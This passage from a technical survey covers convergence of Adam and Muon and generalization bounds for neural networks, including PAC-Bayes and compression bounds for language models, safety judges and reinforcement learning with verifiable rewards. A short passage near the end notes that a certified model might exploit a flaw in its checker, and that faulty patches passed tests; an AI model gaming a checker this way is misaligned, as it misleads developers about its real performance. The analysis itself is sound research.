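With a weight of 0.999, a common setting, the average barely changes between steps and the parameter falls by about 0.52α every three steps, as it should. But Adam would also fail with this setting on a problem with a sufficiently rare and large gradient. Reddi and colleagues choose the problem after fixing Adam's settings, whereas Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2022) fix the problem first in *Adam Can Converge Without Any Modification on Update Rules*. They prove that on a given smooth problem, Adam gets close to a stationary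 point if this weight is close enough to 1 and the momentum weight is below the square root of this weight. How close it gets depends on the noise in the gradients. The theorem makes Adam's practical success less puzzling, but the weight it requires depends on the problem.

### Convergence of Muon

Because idealized Muon equalizes the directions of each gradient matrix, the length of its steps doesn't depend on how large the gradient is. A version of the descent lemma still applies. Let N be the sum of the gradient matrix's singular values, which are its sizes in its separate directions. If L bounds how fast the gradient changes under such steps, each step lowers the loss by at least αN − ½Lα². Adding up the drops over T steps gives

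min N ≤ (F(w₀) − F*)/(αT) + ½Lα

With α proportional to 1/√T, the bound falls as 1/√T, the same rate as for the gradient norm in exact gradient descent. In *On the Convergence Analysis of Muon*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2025) also include momentum and minibatch noise and get a rate of 1/T^(1/4), which matches ordinary stochastic gradient descent. They find that Muon can do better than gradient descent when the matrix of second derivatives is close to low rank.

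If the learning rate stays fixed, the last term of the bound never disappears. For example, on the loss ½w² with a learning rate of 0.1, idealized Muon moves w by 0.1 at every step. Starting from w = 0.05, it alternates between 0.05 and −0.05 forever, so the learning rate has to decrease for Muon to converge even on this simple loss.

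## From training examples to new examples

A network with zero training loss may have memorized its examples. To rule this out, theorems bound the generalization gap, the difference between population loss and training loss. Classical bounds depend only on how many functions the network could compute, and for large networks they are far above 100%. Newer bounds also depend on the labels or the training algorithm. They can be much smaller, but they assume networks or learning rates unlike those used in practice.

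### Counting the possible networks

By Hoeffding's inequality, from the first section, the observed and true error rates of a function fixed in advance differ by more than t with probability at most 2e^(−2nt²). To cover a function that training picks, suppose that it must come from a fixed list of N functions. The probability that at least one of N events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. So the chance that any function on the list has a gap above t is at most 2Ne^(−2nt²). Setting this equal to η and solving for t gives a bound that holds for the whole list at once, with probability at least 1 − η:

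gap ≤ √( (ln N + ln(2/η)) / 2n )

Since it holds for every function on the list, it holds for the one that training picks. This strategy is called uniform convergence.

A network with 10⁹ parameters of 16 bits each has 2^(16,000,000,000) possible settings, so ln N is about 1.1 × 10¹⁰. With a million examples, the bound on the gap is about 74, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1. Bringing the bound down to 1 would take 5.5 billion independent examples, and bringing it down to 5 percentage points would take 2.2 trillion. Giving some settings more weight than others can make the bound much smaller, and a later section covers bounds calculated that way for trained language models.

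### VC dimension and Rademacher complexity

Many parameter settings compute the same function, so counting settings overstates a network's flexibility. The VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is instead based on the labellings a class of functions can produce. A class of two-valued functions shatters a set of points if it can produce every possible labelling of them, and its VC dimension is the size of the largest set it shatters. For straight lines in the plane this is 3, because lines can split three points at the corners of a triangle in all eight ways, but no four points in all sixteen. On n examples, a class with VC dimension v produces at most about n^v labellings, so v ln n roughly replaces ln N.

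*Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) gives the resulting bound for ReLU networks as proportional to the depth times the width, divided by √n. With five layers of 1,024 units and 60,000 examples, that expression is about 21. The theory is correct for the worst possible data source, where any learner needs a number of examples proportional to the VC dimension, but networks aren't trained on such a source in practice.

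Rademacher complexity takes the actual inputs into account. Give each training input a random label σᵢ, either 1 or −1, find the function in the class that agrees with these labels best, and average over the random labels:

R = E[ max_h (1/n) Σ σᵢh(xᵢ) ]

A class containing a single function has R = 0, and a class that can fit any labelling has R = 1. For functions with outputs of 1 and −1, the true error rate exceeds the training error rate by at most about R, plus a small term like the one in Hoeffding's inequality. R can be small even for a model with very many parameters. For example, R is at most B/√n for linear functions with a weight vector of length at most B and inputs of length at most 1.

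### Fitting random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained standard image networks once on the true labels and once on random labels, with the same learning rate and other settings. A small Inception network with 1.6 million parameters reached 100% training accuracy on CIFAR-10 both times. Its test accuracy was 85.75% with the true labels and 9.78% with random ones, close to the 10% expected from guessing. On ImageNet, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of about a million random labels from 1,000 classes. Training on random labels took longer only by a small constant factor, and the networks could also fit images made of pure noise.

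The two CIFAR-10 runs used the same network, images and number of examples, so a bound that depends only on those things is the same for both. It must be at least 90 percentage points, the gap with random labels, which makes it nearly useless for the true labels, where the gap was 14 points. The experiment also comes close to measuring Rademacher complexity directly, and the result is near 1.

Zhang and colleagues prove that an ordinary two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d parameters can fit any labels on n distinct inputs of d numbers each. The network projects each input to a different number, and each hidden unit switches on just below one of these numbers. Only one unit is active on the input with the smallest number, so its output weight can be set to give the right label. Setting the next unit's output weight then corrects the second input without changing the output on the first, and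 so on. For CIFAR-10 this takes about 103,000 parameters.

Explicit regularization, meaning deliberate restraints such as a penalty on large weights (weight decay), doesn't explain the good test results either. Without weight decay and random cropping of the images, the Inception network's test accuracy fell only from 89.05% to 85.75%.

Gradient descent can reach a low training error even on random labels. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that this should not happen if gradient descent only ever reaches a small, simple part of what the network can represent. A useful bound therefore has to depend on the labels. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes such a bound, by Arora and colleagues, for very wide networks. It grows with √(yᵀK⁻¹y/n), where y is the list of labels and K is the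 limiting tangent kernel. In the earlier example of two nearly identical inputs, K had eigenvalues 1 and 0.01, so yᵀK⁻¹y is 2 if both labels are 1, and 200 if one is 1 and the other −1.

### Where uniform convergence fails

Nagarajan and Kolter constructed a case in which uniform convergence fails even when applied only to the functions that training produces. Each input has a short signal part, which determines the label, and a long noise part of p random numbers, each with variance 32/p. A linear classifier starts at zero and takes one gradient step on each of n examples. Its weights on the noise part are then the sum of the training examples' noise vectors, each multiplied by its example's label.

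On a new example, the signal contributes 4 in favour of the correct label. If p is 1,000 times n, the noise contributes a random amount of typical size 1, so the classifier mislabels about 4 new examples in 100,000. On a training example, the noise contributes about +32 because the weights contain that example's own noise vector. Reversing the sign of the noise in every training example changes this contribution to about −32 and the total to about −28, so the classifier gets all n altered examples wrong.

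The altered dataset is exactly as likely as the original because the noise is symmetric. A uniform bound may exclude a small fraction η of datasets, but it must exclude the same ones for every classifier. With η = 0.05, for at least 90% of datasets, neither the dataset nor its altered version is excluded. The bound then has to cover a classifier that has almost no population error but a 100% error rate on a dataset that isn't excluded, so it can't be much below 1. This holds even though every classifier considered is very accurate on new data.

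Nagarajan and Kolter found something similar when they trained a two-layer ReLU network with 100,000 units to tell apart points on two concentric spheres, of radius 1 and 1.1, in 1,000 dimensions. Test error fell as they added training data. But when they moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match, the trained network misclassified essentially all of the moved points.

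They also found that some published bounds get worse with more data. In a five-layer network trained on MNIST one example at a time, test error fell as n^(−0.43), where n is the number of training examples, while two bounds based on the size of the weights grew at least as fast as n^0.68. At these rates, 16 times as much data would cut the error by 70% and multiply the bounds by more than six. The bounds behaved better with larger minibatches.

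One objection is that the gap in the construction is harmless, since the classifier does worse on the altered dataset than on new data. Nagarajan and Kolter concede that their theorem wouldn't apply to a truly one-sided bound, but argue that existing techniques, including the PAC-Bayes bounds discussed in a later section, are two-sided in effect. Their result also doesn't cover training with explicit regularization, such as weight decay.

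Another possible reply is to delete the noise weights and bound the error of the simple classifier that remains. They answer, correctly, that this doesn't fully explain why the original classifier works. But their own proof that the original classifier has low error also handles the noise separately, by showing that it rarely outweighs the signal on new inputs. Their construction therefore seems to show that uniform convergence can't be the whole explanation, though it could still be one step in it.

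### Replacing one example

Stability arguments are based on how much the trained model changes when a single training example is replaced, so they don't have to consider all functions at once. A training method is ε-uniformly stable if, for any dataset, such a replacement changes the expected loss on any input by at most ε. *Train faster, generalize better* (Hardt, Recht and Singer, 2015) gives a short proof that the expected generalization gap is then also at most ε.

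When a model is trained on a set S, its expected loss on a fresh example z is the population loss. If z replaces one example in S and the model is retrained, its expected loss on z is the expected training loss, because z is now an ordinary member of the training set. The two training sets differ in only one example, so the two expected losses differ by at most ε.

To find ε for stochastic gradient descent, Hardt and colleagues compare two runs that use the same random order on datasets differing in one example. Suppose the loss is convex and smooth with constant L, its gradient on any example has length at most G, and the learning rate α is at most 2/L. A step on a shared example can't move the two runs further apart. A step on the differing example can add 2αG to the distance, but this example comes up with probability 1/n. After T steps the expected distance is at most 2αGT/n, so

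ε ≤ 2αG²T/n

With α = 0.01 and G = 1, the bound after ten passes through the data is 0.2 for any dataset size n. It shrinks as n grows only if α falls too.

Without convexity, a step on a shared example can multiply the distance by up to 1 + αL. At the edge of stability, where αL is about 2, this factor is about 3 at every step, and the bound soon becomes useless. Hardt and colleagues therefore decrease the learning rate as c/t, where t is the step number. The runs are identical until they reach the differing example, which usually takes a while, and by then the learning rate is small. For c = 1/L and losses between 0 and 1, ε grows in proportion to √T/n. For ten passes through a million examples, this is about 0.003, ignoring constant factors. But the learning rates over those ten million steps add up to only 17/L, far less than developers use in practice, so the whole run can move the parameters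 no further than 17 steps at a learning rate of 1/L could.

Zhang and colleagues raise the more basic objection that uniform stability covers every dataset, including those with random labels, so it can't distinguish the run that generalized from the one that didn't. With random labels, their networks had a 90-point gap between training and test accuracy, so training them for that many passes can't have been uniformly stable. *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* (2026) extends the stability claim to momentum, but any version that ignores the labels faces the same objection.

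### Recent rates for deep networks

Several recent theorems show how quickly the population loss falls with n when gradient descent trains a deep, very wide network. Li and colleagues study classification with ReLU networks. They assume that the kernel at the start separates the classes with margin γ, which means that some direction in parameter space, of length 1, initially raises the score of the correct label on every training example at a rate of at least γ. Apart from logarithms, the population loss averaged over training is then at most a constant times

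D⁶ / (γ²n)

where D counts hidden layers. Earlier bounds for deep networks fell only as 1/√n or grew exponentially with depth. The result is also compatible with the random-label experiment, because the labels affect γ. No classifier can get a logistic loss below 0.69 on coin-flip labels, so the theorem itself implies that γ can't then be much larger than D³/√n.

For regression with n training examples, *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent Methods with Deep Neural Networks* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that the excess loss of ReLU networks falls as n^(−2s/(2s+c)). Here s measures how smooth the target function is relative to the kernel, and c, between 0 and 1, measures the kernel's capacity. For s = ½ and c = 1, the rate is 1/√n. *Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves the same rate for networks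 with bounded, smooth activation functions such as tanh. It does so by showing that the network's predictions stay close to those of gradient descent on the infinite-width kernel, whose rate was already known.

The table compares these assumptions with ordinary language-model pretraining. It omits constant and logarithmic factors; d is the input dimension and C is a constant greater than 1.

| | Loss | Nonlinear function | Width | Assumption about the target | Training |
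|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Logistic | ReLU | n³D¹⁶d/γ⁸ | Kernel separates classes with margin γ | Full-batch, αT near n |
| Zhou and colleagues, ReLU | Squared | ReLU | Polynomial in n, D and d | Smoothness s, with 2s + c > 1 | Full-batch or stochastic |
| Zhou and colleagues, smooth | Squared | Bounded and smooth | C^D·d·n^((2s+4)/(2s+c)) for full-batch | Smoothness s, with 2s + c > 1 | Full-batch with about n^(1/(2s+c)) steps, or stochastic |
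| Language-model pretraining | Log-probability | Usually smooth but unbounded | Thousands | Unknown | Minibatches, with Adam or similar |

All three theorems also assume independent examples, inputs of length 1 and an output layer that training leaves alone.

The required widths are far too large to be practical. With 50,000 images of 3,072 numbers each, s = ½ and c = 1, the theorem for smooth functions requires about 10¹⁵ units per layer, not counting a factor that grows exponentially with depth. It also assumes that full-batch training stops after a number of steps proportional to √n, about 220 here ignoring constants, so it doesn't explain why networks trained long enough to fit all their data still predict well. The classification bound can be vacuous even where it applies. For example, with ten hidden layers, a margin of 0.1 and a million examples, D⁶/(γ²n) is 100.

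Much of the required width may be an artefact of the proofs. Li and colleagues trained two-layer networks with 128 units on an artificial problem in which 1/γ is proportional to d, and the test error was about 0.15d²/n, as the theorem predicts. For their runs with 64 examples and d = 6, the width condition would require trillions of units if 1/γ equals d. Their table of earlier results lists the width as D¹⁶/γ⁸, but that is enough only for the training loss, and their theorem about new examples adds the factor n³d.

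The rates are "optimal" in that no method can do better on every target that meets the same assumptions. They imply that a wide enough network matches its kernel, but they cannot explain why the finite network beat the kernel by about 6 points in the earlier CIFAR-10 comparison.

### When fitting noise does little harm

Zhang and colleagues' networks could fit a training set with some wrong labels and still predict fairly well. In *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019) worked out when this is possible for a linear model with more parameters than examples. They study the minimum-norm solution, the shortest weight vector that fits every label exactly. A later section connects this solution to gradient descent.

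Suppose the inputs of 1,000 examples with noisy labels vary strongly, with variance 1, in ten directions that matter for the label, and weakly, with variance 0.001, in 100,000 other directions. Fitting the noise in one label adds a small multiple of that example's weak part to the weights. The squared length of the weak part is about 100, but its inner product with a new example's weak part is typically about 0.3. A correction of 1 on the training example therefore changes the new prediction by about 0.003. A thousand such corrections with random signs add up to about 0.1, which adds 0.01 to the squared error if the noise has variance 1. The noise vectors in Nagarajan and Kolter's construction were harmless on new data for the same reason.

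In general, Bartlett and colleagues show that the extra error due to noise is, up to constant factors, the noise variance times

k/n + n/R

Here k is the number of strong directions and R is the effective number of weak ones, which is the square of the sum of their variances divided by the sum of their squared variances. In the example both terms are 0.01. With 2,000 weak directions, n/R would be 0.5. The total variance of the weak directions must also be small compared with n, because they absorb some of the signal too. In the example they shrink the ten useful weights by about 9%.

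These conditions are hard to satisfy together, because there must be many weak directions but their variances must have a small sum. In a fixed infinite-dimensional space, variances that fall as 1/k² fall too fast, and variances that fall as 1/k have an infinite sum. Among sequences of the form 1/(k^a ln^b(k + 1)), only those with a = 1 and b > 1 satisfy both conditions. The conditions are much easier to satisfy in finite dimensions, provided that the dimension grows faster than n and the inputs contain a little noise in every direction.

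The theorem also assumes that the true relationship is linear apart from noise. According to *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting* (2022), if it isn't, the minimum-norm solution generally doesn't approach the best linear predictor, however much data there is. Overfitting also doesn't seem to be fully benign in real networks. When Zhang and colleagues randomized a growing share of the CIFAR-10 labels, test error rose steadily towards 90%. "Benign" also refers only to the average error on new inputs, and the model still reproduces every wrong label at the training inputs.

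### Examples that are not independent

All of these bounds depend on the number of independent examples, and web text contains fewer of them than its size suggests. If every document appears ten times, the effective n is a tenth of the nominal one and Hoeffding's margin is about three times wider. Tokens within a document also depend on each other, so a trillion tokens in documents of 1,000 tokens each amount to at most a billion independent examples. This makes the margin about 32 times wider than it would be if every token were independent. Documents that quote each other or follow the same template reduce the number further.

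Copies also make held-out tests underestimate error. If a tenth of the test set duplicates training documents, a network that has memorized them and gets 30% of new cases wrong will have a measured error rate of 27%.

On a first pass through independent data, every example is new to the network, so its loss on an example just before the update is an unbiased estimate of the population loss at that moment. The average of these losses over the pass measures performance on new examples without any bound on the network's complexity. This argument suits pretraining that uses most of its text only once. It fails from the second pass on, and undetected copies mean that even a single pass can repeat examples. Hardt and colleagues developed their stability bounds partly to cover multiple passes, but those bounds also assume that the original examples were independent.

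Human judgements used to train a reward model can be dependent too. If 100 people supply a million comparisons, collecting more from the same people averages out their random errors but not the preferences they share.

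## Generalisation bounds computed for large models

Counting parameter settings gave a vacuous bound for a network with a billion parameters. The same argument gives useful bounds for large language models if we assign some settings far more weight than others before seeing the data. Researchers have computed such bounds for models with billions of parameters, but most apply to a compressed or randomized substitute for the model developers would otherwise use. Where labelled data are plentiful, a held-out test set gives a tighter bound with less work.

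### Short descriptions

The counting argument split the allowed failure probability η equally among N functions, but the shares can be unequal. Choose a weight P(h) for every model h before looking at the training examples, so that the weights add up to at most 1, and let Hoeffding's inequality fail for h with probability ηP(h). The failure probabilities then add up to at most η. With probability at least 1 − η, every model satisfies

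population error ≤ training error + √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/η)) / 2n )

Learning theorists call this the Occam bound, after Occam's razor, because the usual weights favour simple models. If a code gives each model a string of bits, and no string is the beginning of another, then a model h whose string has C bits can have the weight P(h) = 2^(−C), because these weights add up to at most 1. The term ln(1/P(h)) is then about 0.69C, so each bit of description adds the same amount under the square root.

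Suppose developers fine-tune a model on 10,000 prompts and want 95% confidence. If the update to the model takes 100 bits to describe, the penalty is √((69.3 + 3.0)/20,000), or about 6 percentage points. For an update of 10 million bits, the penalty is about 1,860 points. The bound becomes vacuous when the penalty reaches 100 points, at about 29,000 bits, or less than four kilobytes.

A base model of any size adds nothing to the penalty, because the program that decodes the update can contain anything fixed in advance. But the base model must not depend on the 10,000 prompts, so the theorem doesn't apply if the pretraining text included them.

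### Averaging over many models

A PAC-Bayes bound (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") covers a randomized model, which draws its parameters from a probability distribution Q each time it makes a prediction. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, give a standard version, which holds for every Q at once with probability at least 1 − η:

average population error ≤ average training error + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/η)) / 2n )

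Again, P must be fixed in advance. KL(Q‖P), the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) over models h drawn from Q. It is large when Q concentrates on models that P gave little weight.

Randomizing the parameters can lower the penalty. Suppose one parameter has a normal distribution under P, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and training sets it to 0.5. If the network still works when this parameter varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the parameter adds about 1.9 to the divergence. If the network works only with a standard deviation of 0.001 or less, the parameter adds at least about 6.5. Networks whose loss barely changes when their parameters change therefore get better bounds.

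When Q puts all its probability on one model h, the divergence is ln(1/P(h)) and the bound becomes the Occam bound with an extra ln(2√n) term. For n = 10,000 examples, this term loosens the bound about as much as eight more bits of description would. *A DPI-PAC-Bayesian Framework for Generalization Bounds* (2025) describes removing it as an open question.

Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, credit Dziugaite and Roy (2017) with an early non-vacuous bound for neural networks. Dziugaite and Roy optimized the distribution Q over weights directly, so their bound covered a small randomized network. By 2024, Lotfi and colleagues had used compression to obtain non-vacuous bounds for language models such as GPT-2 and LLaMA 2. They restricted fine-tuning to a small set of random directions and rounded the result to a few bits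 per number. Than and Phan point out that these bounds cover only the compressed models, which can be considerably worse than the originals.

Lotfi and colleagues also had to limit the log-probability loss, which can be arbitrarily large. They did this by mixing the model's prediction with a small share of a uniform guess, as described in *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, 2026). With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a share of 0.001, every token has a probability of at least 1 in 50 million, so the loss can't exceed 25.6 bits.

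### Pretrained language models

Pretraining is harder to bound than fine-tuning because the description must include the whole model. Suppose developers train on 20 tokens per parameter, about the ratio that makes best use of a given amount of compute, and round each parameter to 4 bits. The description then takes 0.2 bits per token, however large the model is. If the tokens were independent, the square root in the Occam bound would be about 0.26. Multiplying by the loss range of 25.6 bits gives a penalty of 6.7 bits per token, which is more than the loss of a good language model.

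*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) replaces Hoeffding's inequality with one that allows tokens to depend on earlier tokens and accounts for how much the loss varies from token to token. This variation decreases as models grow, and the information stored per parameter apparently does too, so the bound on the gap between training and population loss shrinks with scale. The bound depends on compressing the model. According to *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026), the best earlier bounds relied on weights rounded to 4 bits.

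Qiu and colleagues get a shorter description by encoding a training run instead of the parameters it produces. A student model generates candidate batches of text from a known random seed. A teacher model, trained on real data, selects one using a rule that makes the selected batches follow the teacher's distribution. The student trains on that batch, and the process repeats. Given the initial student and the seed, the list of selections is enough to rerun the training and recover the final student exactly. When the teacher and student nearly agree, almost any candidate is acceptable, so each selection takes only a few bits to record.

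For models trained at the compute-optimal ratio, the list comes to about 1 bit per parameter. According to Qiu and colleagues, this gives the best bounds so far for billion-parameter language models, better even than 4-bit rounding would give if it caused no errors. But the bounds cover only the student, which trains entirely on text it generated itself, and not the teacher, which is the model trained in the normal way.

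### Prompts and safety judges

When developers adapt an existing model, the description used in the bound only has to cover the adaptation. In *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025) searched for a prompt that would make Gemini 2.0 Flash good at recognizing hate speech. They weighted each prompt by the probability a language model assigned it, given a short description of the task. The prompt with the best bound was "Is this hate speech?", which takes about 25 bits to describe under this weighting.

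With 160 examples and 90% confidence, the error bound for this prompt was 46.8%, while its test error was 11.2%. A longer prompt, which Madras and colleagues had optimized for accuracy alone, had a test error of 14.1% but a bound of 163%, or 95% after they adjusted for its smaller sample. These bounds apply to the prompted model as people would use it, because the method doesn't compress or randomize anything.

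Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, bound the error rate of models that classify other models' outputs as safe or unsafe. They train an extremely small update to an existing safety classifier. In their smallest example, each of the 32 layers has one trainable number, rounded to 2 bits, and a 16-bit scale. The scales take up 512 of the 576 bits, and sharing one scale across all layers reduces the total to 80. With 10,000 examples, this would cut the Occam penalty from about 14 percentage points to 5. The bound covers the rounded classifier, which developers can deploy as it is.

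The guarantee holds only if the weights, system prompt and incoming prompts of the model being judged stay the same. If developers train that model with the judge as its reward, its outputs change and the guarantee no longer applies.

### A bound for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) claim the first non-vacuous bounds for billion-parameter models trained by reinforcement learning against an automatic checker. Such models are harder to bound because the reward depends on randomly sampled answers as well as the prompts. The probability of each answer also changes with the model, and there are too many possible answers to average over exactly.

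Zhu and colleagues separate the sampling noise from the model with the Gumbel-max trick. For each token in the vocabulary, they draw a random number from the Gumbel distribution and add it to the logarithm of the token's probability. They then output the token with the largest total. This reproduces the model's probabilities exactly. For example, if a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and "no" a probability of 0.1, the logarithms are −0.11 and −2.30. If the noise is 0.2 for "yes" and 0.5 for "no", the totals are 0.09 and −1.80, so the output is "yes". If the noise for "no" is 3.0 instead, its total is 0.70 and the output is "no".

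The noise has the same distribution for every model, and a whole answer is now a fixed function of the prompt, the noise and the model. A prompt together with its noise can therefore play the role of an ordinary training example. For n prompts, k answers to each prompt, rewards between 0 and 1, and an update that takes C bits, the theorem guarantees with probability at least 1 − η that for every model at once,

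expected reward ≥ average observed reward − (1 + 1/√k) √( (C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/η)) / 2n )

The 1 in the first bracket accounts for the difference between the training prompts and new ones, and 1/√k accounts for random variation in the sampled answers. Both terms come from Hoeffding's inequality with description-length weights. The bound includes the term 2 ln C because the encoding must mark where the description ends.

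The application may not need this device. If developers sample the answers after training, each prompt's expected reward is already a fixed function of the prompt and the model, and estimating it requires no penalty for description length. Removing the penalty would improve the bounds in the experiments below by less than one percentage point.

### A policy update of under a kilobyte

Zhu and colleagues started from Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters. In each of four domains, they first trained a teacher by ordinary reinforcement learning with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices. The compression ratio they report suggests that a teacher's update takes tens of millions of bits, so its penalty would be several hundred percentage points.

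Zhu and colleagues then trained a student, the same base model with only 16 trainable numbers at each of 249 places, 3,984 in all. Fixed random matrices spread these numbers over the full weight matrices. The student wrote answers, and training moved its probability for each token towards the teacher's. This method, on-policy distillation, gives feedback on every token instead of one reward per answer. Finally, they rounded each trainable number to one of five values. The theorem applies however the final model is found, so the teacher's size doesn't loosen the student's bound.

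The checkers compared mathematical answers symbolically, ran unit tests on programs, required exact matches on general-knowledge questions, and compared the results of SQL database queries. The last column of the table below applies the formula with 64 answers per prompt and 95% confidence. It includes 2.2 points because Zhu and colleagues estimated the average reward from a random sample of 4,096 training prompts.

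| Domain | Training prompts | Update size in bits | Penalty in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 10.9 |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 7.7 |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 8.3 |
| Text to SQL | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 6.0 |

The guaranteed accuracies were 9 to 51 percentage points above the base model's measured accuracy and 6 to 11 points below the student's. The second range is the size of the penalties in the table, because each bound is the student's measured accuracy minus a penalty. Zhu and colleagues present this range as evidence that the bounds are tight, but only a test on fresh prompts would show how far the student's true accuracy is from the bound.

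The improvement over the base model is more informative, since it shows that the student learned something that carries over to new prompts. Some of the improvement may come from learning the required answer format, because the checkers for general knowledge and SQL gave no credit for correct answers in the wrong format.

Distillation was necessary for these results. When Zhu and colleagues trained the tiny update directly by reinforcement learning, the bounds were 15% lower on average. Even the smallest standard LoRA update gave vacuous bounds for the 4-billion-parameter model at every level of rounding. Because of the compression, the guarantee covers only the rounded student, not the teacher. The student kept 84 to 97% of the teacher's accuracy.

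The theorem also requires the base model to be independent of the prompts, and it is unclear whether it was. The mathematics questions come from a public collection released in 2024, and Qwen3.5 came out in February 2026, so its pretraining data may well have included some of them.

### Choosing what to certify

The only properties of a model that affect the bound are the length of its description and its measured reward, so, as Zhu and colleagues point out, this reward need not match the training objective. They trained the SQL teacher with rewards of 1 for a correct query, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for a malformed one, but certified the share of correct queries. The students' training objective was to match the teacher, so they never optimized the checker's reward directly.

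A generalisation bound can apply to a measure other than the training objective, which is useful when that objective is hard to inspect. For example, developers could train a policy against a learned reward model and then certify the share of answers that pass a stricter check. The measure only has to be bounded, chosen in advance and computable on the training prompts.

The certificate covers the specified measure, not whatever training instilled. Two students with the same score and description length get the same guarantee, even if one solves the tasks and the other exploits a flaw in the checker. In the audit described in the first section, some faulty patches passed their tests. A certificate for the share of passed tests would count all of those patches as successes.

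### Certifying the original network

Than and Phan claim non-vacuous bounds for 30 unmodified image networks, the largest with about 645 million parameters. They divide the space of inputs into regions and calculate a penalty from how many training images fall in each. In the simplest version, the penalty adds 36.65 percentage points to every network's training error.

The formula can't be right in general. Than and Phan assume only independent examples and a bounded loss, and both assumptions hold for random labels, so the formula should apply to Zhang and colleagues' network, which fitted 95.2% of random ImageNet labels. It would bound that network's error at about 41%, but any network's error on fresh random labels from 1,000 classes is at least 99.9%.

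Bazinet and colleagues use a sounder method that pairs the original network with a simpler surrogate that already has a bound. Whenever the original network is wrong about an input, either the surrogate is wrong too or the two disagree. The original's error rate is therefore at most the surrogate's error rate plus the rate of disagreement. Developers can estimate the rate of disagreement from unlabelled data.

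Bazinet and colleagues bounded the error of an image network whose test error on CIFAR-10 was 5.84%. A compressed surrogate gave a bound of 35.1% and a randomized one gave 28.1%. The tightest bound, 17.4%, was a held-out test bound from a surrogate trained on a random subset of the data and tested on the rest. The researchers measured disagreement between the network and its surrogates on about 9,000 images kept out of training. With labels for those images, testing the original network directly would have bounded its error below 7%. Their method is most useful when unlabelled data are plentiful and labels are expensive.

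### A plain held-out test

A held-out test has no penalty for description length, because the model doesn't depend on the test examples. P(h) is therefore 1 in the Occam bound, and 10,000 test examples give a penalty of 1.2 percentage points for a model of any size.

An exact calculation gives an even tighter bound. Given the number of test errors, it finds the largest true error rate at which the chance of seeing that many errors or fewer is still at least η. If a model makes 200 errors on 10,000 test examples, the bound at 95% confidence is about 2.25%, compared with 3.2% from Hoeffding's inequality. Bazinet and colleagues note that no bound based on the number of errors alone can be tighter.

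In Zhu and colleagues' mathematics domain, setting aside 4,096 of the 456,285 questions would have left over 99% for training. A bound computed on the held-out questions would have had a penalty of about 2 points instead of 10.9, and it could have covered the teacher, whose accuracy was 6 to 11 points higher than the student's in the three domains other than SQL. Zhu and colleagues use such a bound, which has no compression term, when they test students on prompts from other domains.

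When labelled prompts are plentiful, a held-out test would show whether a model trained this way overfits or generalizes, so the claim that this remains unclear without theoretical verification seems wrong. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) describes the best PAC-Bayes bounds for neural networks as significantly weaker than estimates from an ordinary split into training and test data. Both methods fail if future inputs come from a different source, and both bound an average, which can hide rare failures.

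The case for using the training data is stronger when labels are scarce, because setting aside some of only 30 examples can make the model noticeably worse. In *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?*, Foong and colleagues (2021) compared the two approaches on small artificial problems, optimizing the PAC-Bayes bounds numerically. These bounds were competitive with a commonly used test-set bound, but the sharpest test-set bounds gave better guarantees. Lamb and colleagues give scarce labels as a reason for their method, since safety judgements are costly to collect.

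Compression bounds also hold for all models at once, so developers can compare any number of candidates on the training data and pick the best. Held-out tests allow this too, with a small increase in the penalty. If developers choose among 1,000 finished models using 4,096 test examples, it rises from 1.9 to 3.5 percentage points.

A held-out test shows that a model does well on new examples, but doesn't explain why. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal make this argument for their own bound, which is based on how few internal features a model uses. They concede that applying Hoeffding's inequality to the same held-out data would give a tighter bound, but say it would provide "no structural insight".

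Compression bounds do offer some insight of this kind. Lamb and colleagues found that the tightness of their bounds depended more on the complexity of the adaptation than on the size of the base model. Zhu and colleagues' student models improved on the base model with less than a kilobyte of changes, which is too little to store the answers to hundreds of thousands of questions. The improvement must therefore come mostly from something simpler that applies across many questions. But this explains only the update, which draws on abilities already in the base model. The bound treats that model's 4 billion parameters as given.

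## Which of the fitting solutions training selects

When a network has more parameters than constraints, many parameter settings fit the training data equally well but disagree on new inputs. Suppose a linear model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is trained on one example, the input (1, 2) with label 5. The weights (1, 2) and (5, 0) both give zero loss, but on the new input (2, −1) they predict 0 and 10. Gradient descent starting from zero weights always finds (1, 2). Theorists call this tendency to reach particular solutions implicit bias, and for simple models they can prove exactly which solution gradient descent reaches.

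### The shortest solution

The error on the single example x = (1, 2), whose label is 5, is u = w·x − 5. The gradient of ½u² with respect to w is ux, a multiple of the input. Gradient descent started at w = 0 can therefore reach only multiples of (1, 2), and the only one that fits the label is (1, 2) itself.

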